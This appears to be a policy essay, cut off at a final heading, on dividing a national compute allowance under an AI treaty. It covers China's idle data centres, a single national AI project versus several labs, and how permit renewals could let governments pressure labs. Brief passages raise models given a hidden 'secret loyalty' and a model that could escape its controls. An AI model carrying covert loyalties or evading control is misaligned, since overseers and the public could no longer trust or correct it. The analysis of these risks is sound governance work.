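Some of China's compute has gone to places that could not use it. According to Irene and Nick, the state-run Science and Technology Daily described a centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. Fewer than half of its racks held servers, and those servers were busy less than 30% of the time, so the centre did under 15% of the work it was built for. It still cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation and almost 400 more under construction or planned.

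Local governments hoped that a data centre would attract an AI industry. But eastern companies dislike the delay when data has to travel hundreds of miles, and skilled staff are scarce in the west. A newspaper under the industry ministry said in March 2026 that some western hubs still consisted mainly of ordinary computers unsuited to AI.

Data centre vacancy can be high even when AI compute is scarce. Everlyn and colleagues explain that China built many of its data centres for small customers before the AI boom. An empty hall wastes a building and a power connection, but it would not use up any of a national allowance that counted installed chips. An idle chip wastes scarce compute and would use up part of that allowance.

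The central government is connecting data centres through the national integrated computing network, a project begun in 2021, so that users can send work to whichever centre has spare capacity. One part of it, China Computing Net, is led by Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory and is meant to let researchers and companies buy compute much as they buy electricity. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for completing the network alongside further work on the hubs, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026).

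A test platform at the laboratory now shows each region's AI capacity in real time. It covers all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. The connected centres have 1.37 million petaFLOPS, or 73% of the official national total. Other users can run work on a connected machine only if its owner accepts the work and their software runs on its chips. Software compatibility is a serious obstacle when the centres use chips from several makers. The official figures do not include how much work the platform has moved from busy centres to idle ones.

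### How private labs have coped

Chinese labs have stayed close to the American leaders despite the shortage. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if American labs stopped Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs.

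The government's distribution of chips only partly explains how Chinese AI companies get computing power. The Beijing lab Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and these were vital to training its Kimi K3 model. Since 19 November 2026, a new American rule has required data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to have a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users. The rule threatens Moonshot's access, and the company has dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. ByteDance has also found its own capacity. It rents nearly all its data centre space and occupies about a fifth of the Chinese total, by Everlyn and colleagues' estimate, while state telecom companies own about a third.

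Labs have also learned to get more from each chip, for example by handling many customers' requests together. But using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty of working with Chinese chips to unreliable and poorly documented software. Nobody can observe how well these labs would have done with more compute, so their success is weak evidence that the shortage did little harm.

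### Lessons for dividing a treaty allowance

China's government rations foreign chips partly to create a market for Chinese ones. It accepts less compute now in the hope of having more once Huawei and its suppliers have grown. Under a binding national cap, China would lose less by turning away Nvidia's chips, because each imported chip would take up room under the cap that a Chinese one could fill. But Chinese production could never raise the total above the cap, so waiting for more supply would eventually stop working.

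A cap might not limit China's computing power at first. If a treaty allowed China 5 million H100-equivalents, it would have far more permits than chips, and the permits would be worth almost nothing. Export controls would still determine how much compute it had. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s from the United States in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In this position, negotiating over imports would matter more than any rule for dividing permits at home.

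A Chinese lab that cannot get H200s may be able to buy Huawei chips, rent compute from a telecom company or use a data centre abroad. Requiring a permit for every chip would remove most of these alternatives, especially if the treaty counted compute by the user's nationality. Officials would then control the whole supply, rather than influencing part of it as they do now.

China's idle centres show the risk of giving regions free permits. Suppose the invented country gave its provinces a tenth of its allowance, or 1 million permits, and they used their chips as little as that western centre did. They would waste at least 850,000 permits, worth about $2.6 billion a year at a rent of $3,000 each. A province that had to pay for its permits, or lost them after leaving them unused for a few months, would probably build less.

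The monitoring platform is closer to what a treaty would need, because a government has to count its compute before it can divide it. China already has a live record of nearly three-quarters of its official capacity. Inspectors would still have to find the rest and explain why the official total is so much higher than Epoch AI's estimate. The gap is several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, so how China's compute is counted could affect other countries more than how China divided its permits.

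## One national AI project or several laboratories

Neither China nor the United States has merged its leading AI labs into one national project, but several Americans have proposed or predicted one as a way to stay ahead of China. A national cap would make such a project much easier to create, because the government could give it nearly all the permits and leave the other labs no legal way to compete.

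| Form | Permit holder | Who decides what to train | Rivals at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | A government agency | Officials and their scientists | None |
| Public-private consortium | A joint venture of the government, labs and cloud companies | The partners, probably with the government having the last word | None at the frontier |
| One licensed company | The company | Its managers, within the terms of the licence | None while the licence lasts |
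| Several labs with shares | Each lab | Each lab, within the law | Yes |

### Proposals and forecasts

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and AGI means AI that at least matches people at every cognitive task. The Commission, which advises Congress, wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a DX rating for AI-related goods, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. It did not ask the labs to merge, so its plan would fit either a consortium or several competing contractors.

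Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected it by 2027 or 2028, once AI had alarmed the US government. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This is mainly a prediction, but he also thinks start-ups are unfit to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

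*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, concludes that it is very unclear whether a single project would be better than several, but that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence at all. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the assumption of those who favor racing that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing more dangerous. Rival countries would have good reason to attack the project, and losing control of such a system would be catastrophic. Whoever ran it would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else at home.

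Plan A, the scenario that AI Futures Project recommends, instead makes all AI research public so that dozens of companies in several countries can catch up with the leaders. All of them then advance slowly together.

The Trump administration speaks of AI as a national project but has left the labs separate. Its Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). When the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry in September 2026, the Vice President spoke in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary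 (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

Some critics want the state to take over the AI companies completely, as Ackerman (2026) advocates in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Belfield thinks this is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

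### How much pooling would gain

In the invented country, labs and newcomers compete for 8.5 million permits, and the largest lab gets 3.4 million under a 40% holding limit. A project with all 8.5 million would have 2.5 times as much compute. This lead can be expressed as months of growth:

months = 12 × log(pooled compute ÷ largest lab's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI has projected, the lead equals about eight months of growth. If it grows threefold, as the world's stock of compute did in 2025, the lead equals ten months. Epoch AI estimates that the five American frontier labs together had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, a difference of about eleven months at the fourfold rate.

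These figures in months are based on every lab's compute continuing to grow. Without a cap, the largest lab would have as much compute as the pool has now in eight months. Under a fixed cap, it could not reach that level by adding chips, so pooling would make the largest possible training run 2.5 times as large for as long as the cap lasted. If progress rises with the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model, the project would also advance 58% faster than the largest lab. A government that accepted the cap to slow AI down would undo part of the cap's effect by pooling, unless it limited how much of the pool went to making models more capable.

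Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that an American project without a cap could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They calculated this in two ways. The first was based on the peak of the Apollo programme, when NASA received about 0.8% of American GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. Three years at that rate would pay for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second assumed the project would pool the chips that American companies were on course to own, giving it 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The machines would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho expect the government could find the power.

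The number of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. If the world had roughly 44 million H100-equivalents by July 2026 and American companies owned almost three-quarters of them, those companies already had more than the expected 27 million. A capped country would have less compute. If its chips ran for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, as Berg and Ho assume, the invented country's pool could do a run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and its largest lab could do one of 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

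A single project would also avoid repeating experiments that rival labs keep secret from each other. Under the 40% limit, the 8.5 million permits go to three labs. Suppose each lab uses half its compute for research, for a total of 4.25 million H100-equivalents, and each uses 0.5 million of that on the same experiments as the other two. One project would run those experiments once and free a million H100-equivalents, so the country could do 31% more distinct research. This gain should not be added to the 2.5-fold lead, which already compares the whole pool with one lab. Labs could get much of the gain without merging if they published their results, as Plan A requires. Some repetition is also useful, since a second lab may find a mistake in the first one's work.

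A national project could gain more research compute by not serving customers. The largest lab has 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research if it uses half its compute for customers. A project that put all 8.5 million into research would have five times as much, an increase that would take about fourteen months if compute grew fourfold a year. But people and businesses would lose the services, and the project would lose the income from them.

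### Speed and cost in earlier programmes

The Manhattan Project is a popular model because it was fast once it got going, but it started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about a possible bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then had to wait months for $6,000 of research money. Aschenbrenner notes that the full effort began only in December 1941. The first test followed in July 1945. By Berg and Ho's figures, the project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, could also claim scarce materials ahead of other war programmes.

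The B-29 bomber, which carried the atomic bomb, cost even more to develop. Boeing designed it, and several companies built it. It flew in combat in June 1944, less than four years after the Army ordered the first prototypes. Wartime urgency and priority access to materials probably explain the speed of both programmes better than their organisation does.

The F-35 fighter is a peacetime example of a multi-firm programme. Lockheed Martin leads it with subcontractors, and allied governments share the cost. Belfield, who uses it as a model for an AI partnership, puts the initial cost at $400 billion and the lifetime cost in the trillions, and admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns. The Pentagon chose Lockheed's design over Boeing's in 2001, but the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015, and by then the Pentagon had no competing design to turn to. A government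 that licensed only one AI company would also lack an alternative if that company fell behind.

Neither case is a close match for AI. The bomb's builders had one product and an unmistakable test of whether it worked, while an AI lab keeps improving a product that millions of people already use. A cap would also remove the main advantage of a crash programme, the government's ability to buy more of everything. Owning and running 8.5 million H100-equivalents at $10,000 each per year would cost $85 billion a year, less than the Manhattan Project's peak in today's terms. More money would not give the project more permits, so it could grow only by taking them from universities, other agencies and the rest of the economy.

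### Racing at home and abroad

Merging the labs would remove the commercial pressure to release a model before a rival does. Forethought thinks the benefit may be modest, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate labs. Competing labs also have some reasons to be careful, such as wanting to look more responsible than their rivals or to expose a rival's faults.

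The effect on China is harder to predict. A larger American lead could give the project time to pause for safety work before its models became dangerous. But China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently, and a project created to beat China would be politically difficult to stop. Forethought thinks centralising would probably intensify the race between the two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

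Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a country might conclude that it should race. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It will then build, despite the risk to everyone. A cap verified by inspections could reverse this decision by lowering the second figure. If inspections convinced the United States that China's chance was only 5%, holding back would be the safer choice.

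They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. If only one of them races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that sees a chance *q* that the other will hold back should do the same if

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above one in nine. The payoffs are invented, but they show why trust matters more than the size of a lead. A secretive national project would weaken that trust. One that was open to inspectors and had a fixed number of chips would do much less damage to it.

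### One target for spies and saboteurs

Supporters of a national project often start with security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set one up, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, but concedes that a national project would be hard to establish and secure. The strictest protection would require background checks, windowless offices and perhaps a ban on foreign staff. Belfield doubts that companies would accept these measures unless the government imposed them on every company. The government could do that without merging the companies, and Forethought believes the government could secure several projects well enough.

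A simple formula shows what is at stake. If *n* labs each have an independent chance *p* of losing a model to spies in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If three labs each have an independent 10% chance of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A single project would therefore be less likely to suffer a theft as long as its own risk was below 27%, even if it attracted more determined spies. But every theft from it would expose the country's best model, while some thefts from separate labs would yield a weaker one. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its military security.

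Katzke and Futerman argue that other countries will keep pace with a national AI project if their spies can get into it, and may attack it if they can't. A single site would also be easier to destroy than several.

A cap would make a stolen model more valuable, since the thief might not have enough permits to train one like it, though the thief would still need permits to run the copy on a large scale. A verified cap could make an attack less likely, because other countries would know how large the project was and that it could not suddenly triple in size.

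### Inspection and concealment

Foreign inspectors would find it easier to watch one project than three labs and their cloud suppliers, but the government would have more reason to deceive them. The government gains little by hiding a private lab's violation, and the lab's rivals and staff have reasons to report one. If the government owned the project, any violation would be its own, and it could use secrecy laws to silence staff. According to Belfield, the Manhattan Project's funding was kept secret even from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress.

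Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could hide a project of this size, because its power use, supply chain and recruitment would reveal it. Those signs would not show what the project was training, so a treaty limiting training runs would still need monitors on the machines.

Belfield sees an advantage in bringing in allies and companies. The partners would have to tell each other when a large run was starting and how much compute it would use. They could pass some of that information to China without revealing how the model worked.

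### Researchers and independent approaches

A national project could put the best researchers from every lab on the same problem, but it would probably lose some of them. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens who might not get a security clearance, and others would refuse to work under military rules. Forethought also expects a national project to have more bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas.

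The formula for thefts also applies to discoveries. If three labs try different ways to solve a safety problem and each has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. To match that, a single project following one approach would need to be more than twice as likely to succeed as any one of the labs. Real labs are less independent than this, because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff. A single project could also try several methods, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued both uranium and plutonium bombs. But its leaders would decide which methods survived, whereas a researcher whose idea is rejected by one of several labs can take it to another.

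Having several labs also creates more chances of an accident, since each lab that trains a dangerous model could lose control of it. Whether this risk outweighs the extra chances of a safety discovery depends on how well the labs share what they learn.

Under a fixed cap, AI can advance only through better chips and better methods. New ideas would then be more valuable, which is a reason to keep several groups working on them. But dividing the permits might leave every group with too few to test ideas on the largest models, a problem that pooling them would avoid.

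### Who would control the only project

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would be a weapon, so the government should command it as it commands the armed forces. He finds it reckless to leave such power to company executives, who might use it to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept the American military in check for a long time, and he would rather rely on them than on a company's board.

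Those checks depend on people who can refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI system would also have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and that a project built quickly and in secret would leave little time to work out how to make it do so. The project would also give the few people in control an advantage that would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

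Forethought describes how someone inside a single national project could give its models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person. With several labs, outsiders with comparable models and expertise might detect it, but a single project would have few such outsiders. A company that competes for customers loses business if it stops selling good models. A single project would have less reason to sell its best ones, so the rest of society would have weaker AI with which to resist the project. Officials could write rules to guard against these risks, but a powerful enough project could ignore them.

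Gibbons compares AI executives with the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on that power. A national AI project might move decisions about AI from several executives to one official, and would need a rule requiring more than one person's consent. A single licensed company looks worse than either a national project or several laboratories, because nobody elected its managers and no domestic rival could challenge them.

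A cap makes the concentration of power in a single project more dangerous, because it would be a crime for a company outside the project to buy chips and try to catch up. Domestic and foreign inspectors would be looking for the machines. Other countries' projects would limit what the government could do abroad, but they would not protect its own citizens. A set-aside for universities and independent labs would keep some expertise outside the project, though 1.5 million protected permits would be a weak counterweight to 8.5 million.

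### Shared facilities and other compromises

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. National projects rank above private ones on legitimacy, security and safety, but below them on avoiding races, keeping the peace, preventing misuse and feasibility. The two have the same total rank, so the choice between them depends on which qualities matter most. The allied project, a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies, ranks first on five of the seven qualities and last on feasibility. The partners would agree to buy the next generation of chips, build one cluster as a trial, and bring in the remaining frontier projects only if the trial went well.

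The labs in a single country could share a training facility in the same way without merging. If the three labs in the example put half their permits into one facility, it would have 4.25 million H100-equivalents, and each lab would use the whole machine for a share of the year proportional to its contribution.

| Lab | Permits contributed (millions) | Days of use a year | Time for a run that would take 100 days on its own chips |
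|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1.70 | 146 | 40 days |
| Lab B | 1.70 | 146 | 40 days |
| Lab C | 0.85 | 73 | 20 days |

Each lab does as much computing in a year as before, but finishes a large run much sooner. The labs keep their own staff, methods and customers. If the law allowed large runs only at the shared facility, inspectors could focus there, although they would still have to check that nobody used the other 4.25 million H100-equivalents for a secret large run. The arrangement suits a cap well because the facility is never idle between one lab's runs. But a lab might have to wait months for its turn. The operator could also learn the lab's secrets, and a government operator could put pressure on the lab.

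Forethought suggests a compromise that centralises more. A national project would do only safety tests and pre-training, which is the first and usually the largest stage of training. It would then have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Under a cap, the project would hold the training permits, and the companies would hold enough permits to serve their customers. Forethought has not seen a design robust enough to stop such a project from abusing its position.

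If the labs stayed separate, the government could limit how far any one of them got ahead. Forethought mentions a rule that would make the leading lab sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in software) of its best model. When effective compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gap takes about 20 months to close. Under a fixed cap it would take longer, because the number of chips could not grow, so the government might want to require the sale of newer models.

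More recently, Forethought has looked at an international coalition modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites and ran it as a commercial service. A national facility could use similar voting rules, but giving labs votes in proportion to their permits would not make their influence proportional. If Labs A and B each had 40% of the votes and Lab C had 20%, any two could form a majority, so Lab C would have as much power over the schedule as Lab A despite holding half as many permits.

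## How control of the allowance can become control of the laboratories

A government that issues compute permits can control AI labs without merging or owning them. A lab cannot legally run its chips without permits, and permits expire. Whoever decides on renewal can ask for things that no law requires, such as a contract on the army's terms or a model that avoids criticising the president. Officials may not have to ask, because a lab that needs their approval next year has a reason to guess what would please them.

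### What a lab would give up to keep its permits

Suppose Lab A in the invented country has to renew its 4.29 million permits. Each machine earns $13,000 a year and costs $3,000 to run, now that Lab A has paid for it. Without permits, Lab A would lose $10,000 per machine, or $42.9 billion a year. It does better to accept a demand if

cost of complying < added chance of losing the permits by refusing × value of the permits

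If refusing adds only 5 percentage points to that chance, Lab A should accept any demand that costs less than about $2.1 billion a year. Officials can therefore gain a lot from a threat they will probably never carry out.

The added chance depends mostly on how much discretion the law leaves over renewal. It is close to zero if the law requires renewal for every lab that pays its fees and passes inspection. A right of appeal also reduces it, but only if the lab can keep its machines running during the appeal. An 18-month lawsuit with the machines off would cost Lab A $64 billion, so it would probably settle. A lab may also have little to sue over when a revocable licence lapses, whereas a government that takes property usually has to pay for it.

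Longer permits help less if they all expire together. If all of Lab A's permits last eight years and expire at once, whoever is president that year has enormous power over it. If they last five years and a fifth expire each year, Lab A could lose 0.86 million permits for five years by refusing a demand. The loss would total the same $42.9 billion, but four-fifths of its machines would still be running, so it could go to court.

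### Broadcasting licences

American radio and television stations have operated under renewable licences since the 1930s. Licences originally lasted three years at most. Under the Communications Act of 1934, stations do not own their frequencies, and the FCC must judge whether renewing a licence serves the public interest. The same law forbids the agency to censor programmes.

In September 1972, during the Watergate scandal, President Nixon said on a White House tape that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" because it owned television stations with licences to renew. Within months, groups that included some of his associates challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. Nobody has proved that the White House organised the challenges. The Post kept the licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that defending them had cost over a million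 dollars. In a December 1972 speech, Nixon's telecommunications adviser, Clay Whitehead, proposed five-year licences and warned local stations that they would have to answer at renewal for bias in network news.

The power to refuse renewal has also done some good. WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi, had supported segregation and kept black people's views off the air. The FCC renewed its licence anyway, but in 1969 a federal appeals court overturned the renewal after a church group sued on behalf of viewers.

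In 1996 Congress reduced the FCC's discretion by allowing eight-year licences and requiring the agency to renew them if a station has served the public interest and committed no serious violations. But officials have found other ways to apply pressure. In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of CBS's owner, Paramount, about three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. The buyer promised the agency it would appoint someone to review complaints of bias.

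That September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, responded to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel by saying "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days, as did Nexstar, a station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger. Carr said that broadcasters have a duty to serve the public interest and that the companies had made their own decisions. In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's owner, Disney, to apply early for renewal of eight licences that were due to expire in 2028 or later. The agency cited an inquiry into Disney's diversity policies, but Trump had just called for ABC to fire Kimmel.

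Long licences did not end the pressure, because companies still needed officials' approval for mergers. A compute law would have the same weakness if officials could refuse permit transfers or recall permits early. It would also need its own ban on using permits to influence what models say.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Even without a compute cap, the US government has some power over AI labs. Its dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a defence contract. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

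According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the military. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with it.

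The Pentagon argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, wanted a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. A Pentagon official later said that Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

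The district judge ruled for Anthropic in August. Unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access or change a model once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The judge found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate Pentagon designation under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the Defense Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing the dangers of interfering during a war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic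 has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had other customers. If the Pentagon had been able to block Anthropic's permits, refusing could have stopped all the company's computing. The D.C. Circuit's decision suggests that a lab could not count on the courts if officials cited national security.

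### An unpublished framework for new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the system covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

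Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The department did not publish its reasons. Anthropic said the concern was a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which the company considered minor.

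Officials soon let about 100 organisations use Mythos again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and then withdrew the controls after a review with Anthropic. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. It got approval for a general release in July.

In August the White House showed the finished framework to a few companies and told them it would not be published. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and does not clearly define which of them count as state of the art. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

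Critics on the left and right call the system de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the system could be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules. The government's stated aim is to protect computer networks from attack, and the Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could train models to score just below the threshold, but that does not justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the way to challenge a decision.

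### Public ownership of AI companies

A government could also influence the labs as a shareholder. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would give the public half of the major AI companies, held in a fund he values at $7 trillion. An independent commission would use the shares to block harmful decisions, and the fund would pay Americans a dividend. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the promised dividend at 5% of the fund's value a year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. OpenAI has suggested a 5% public stake in the major labs, and Trump said in October that he might seek a stake.

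Cameron objects that technology companies pay small dividends, and that a fund created to slow AI companies down would reduce the value of the shares it holds. A public stake would also give a government that allocates permits a conflict of interest. If the government owned half of Lab A and none of the newcomers, moving permits worth $1 billion from the newcomers to Lab A would add $500 million to the public fund.

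Control through shares is at least easier to see than pressure over permits. A commission that votes against a new model must do so openly, as an owner, whereas an official can delay renewing a permit without explaining why.

### Which law would let a president divide compute

No American law mentions dividing compute. Export controls cover foreign access, so they could not set how many chips each American lab may run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings involving a foreign interest, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs.

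The allocation power in the Defense Production Act comes closest. Allocating a material to the military has always meant limiting what other users get. This weakens an objection from a reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post, who argued that Congress meant the act to increase production, so using it to limit data centres would be a novel reversal. A more serious problem is that courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without such authorisation, even though the country was at war in Korea.

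A treaty would probably not fill the gap by itself, because treaties of this kind usually need a further law before American courts will enforce them against companies. Congress would have to set the national total based on the treaty, say who needs a permit, and choose how to divide the total. It would also have to create penalties, appeals and inspection powers. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple help unlock an iPhone ended before a court ruled on it, so a compute law should say exactly what inspectors may demand.

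The commenter expected this to take four to six years, but another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws in days. The EPA started quickly on refrigerant gases, which suggests that the rules themselves need not take long, although the agency had earlier programmes to build on.

### Compensation for idle chips

Owners would have to switch off 4 million machines in the invented country. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for property it takes for public use, so if it seized chips for a national project, it would almost certainly owe their market value. It may not have to pay if it only orders owners to switch them off. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for other industries. In 1958 the Supreme Court held, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.*, that the government, which had not used the mines itself,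 did not owe the owners compensation.

AI companies would argue that they had bought their chips lawfully and expected to use them for years. Courts consider such expectations but give owners of equipment less protection than owners of land. Chips that could be sold to a country with spare permits would also keep some of their value.

Congress could pay compensation even if the Constitution did not require it. If the purchase price of each machine comes to $7,000 a year, the idle chips would cost their owners $28 billion a year until they wore out. Auctioning all 10 million permits at an annual rent of $3,000 each would raise $30 billion a year. The government could therefore compensate the owners for a few years and keep the auction revenue afterwards.

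Congress would also have to decide whether the permits were property. Under American laws on sulphur dioxide and refrigerant gases, permits are not property, so the government can reduce them without paying. If compute permits were permanent property, and investors wanted a 5% return, a $3,000 annual rent would make each one worth $60,000. Cutting the allowance from 10 million to 5 million could then cost the government $300 billion. New Zealand faced a smaller version of this problem after it gave fishing companies quotas in fixed tonnes. In 1990 it changed them to percentages of the total catch, so it could reduce catches without buying quota back. Percentage shares would protect a lab from being singled out while allowing the government to lower the total.

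### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | How it limits officials | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in law | They cannot reward or punish one lab | The formula dates quickly, and only Congress can change it |
| Independent agency | The president cannot dictate its decisions | Voters have less control over it |
| Published decisions | Outsiders can spot favouritism | Publication is slower and may reveal secrets |
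| Long permits | Labs need fewer approvals | Newcomers wait longer, and careless labs keep their permits |
| Court review | A judge can reverse an unfair decision | Cases take time, and judges often defer on security |
| Auction without conditions | Officials do not choose the winners | Rich labs win whatever their safety record |

In the United States, an independent agency may currently offer the least protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, although the law allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. That December, FCC chairman Brendan Carr told senators that his agency was not formally independent. A formula for dividing the allowance is harder to get around because it leaves officials nothing to decide. It works best with staggered permits and a right to keep computing during an appeal.

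All of these rules would make it harder to respond to a new danger. If inspectors found that Lab A's newest model could escape its controls, a formula would still give Lab A its full share of permits. The government would need the power to stop dangerous work quickly, but that power should be separate from the power to allocate permits. An agency could halt a particular model or training run for 30 days, publish its reasons, and ask a judge for an extension. The lab would keep its permits and could use them for other work. Halting a run on a tenth of Lab A's machines would cost the lab at most about $350 million, compared with $3.5 billion for suspending all its permits, so the agency would have much less to threaten it with. The Center for American Progress recommends similar limits on any power to restrict models, including disclosure and access to the courts.

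### Public control and captured officials

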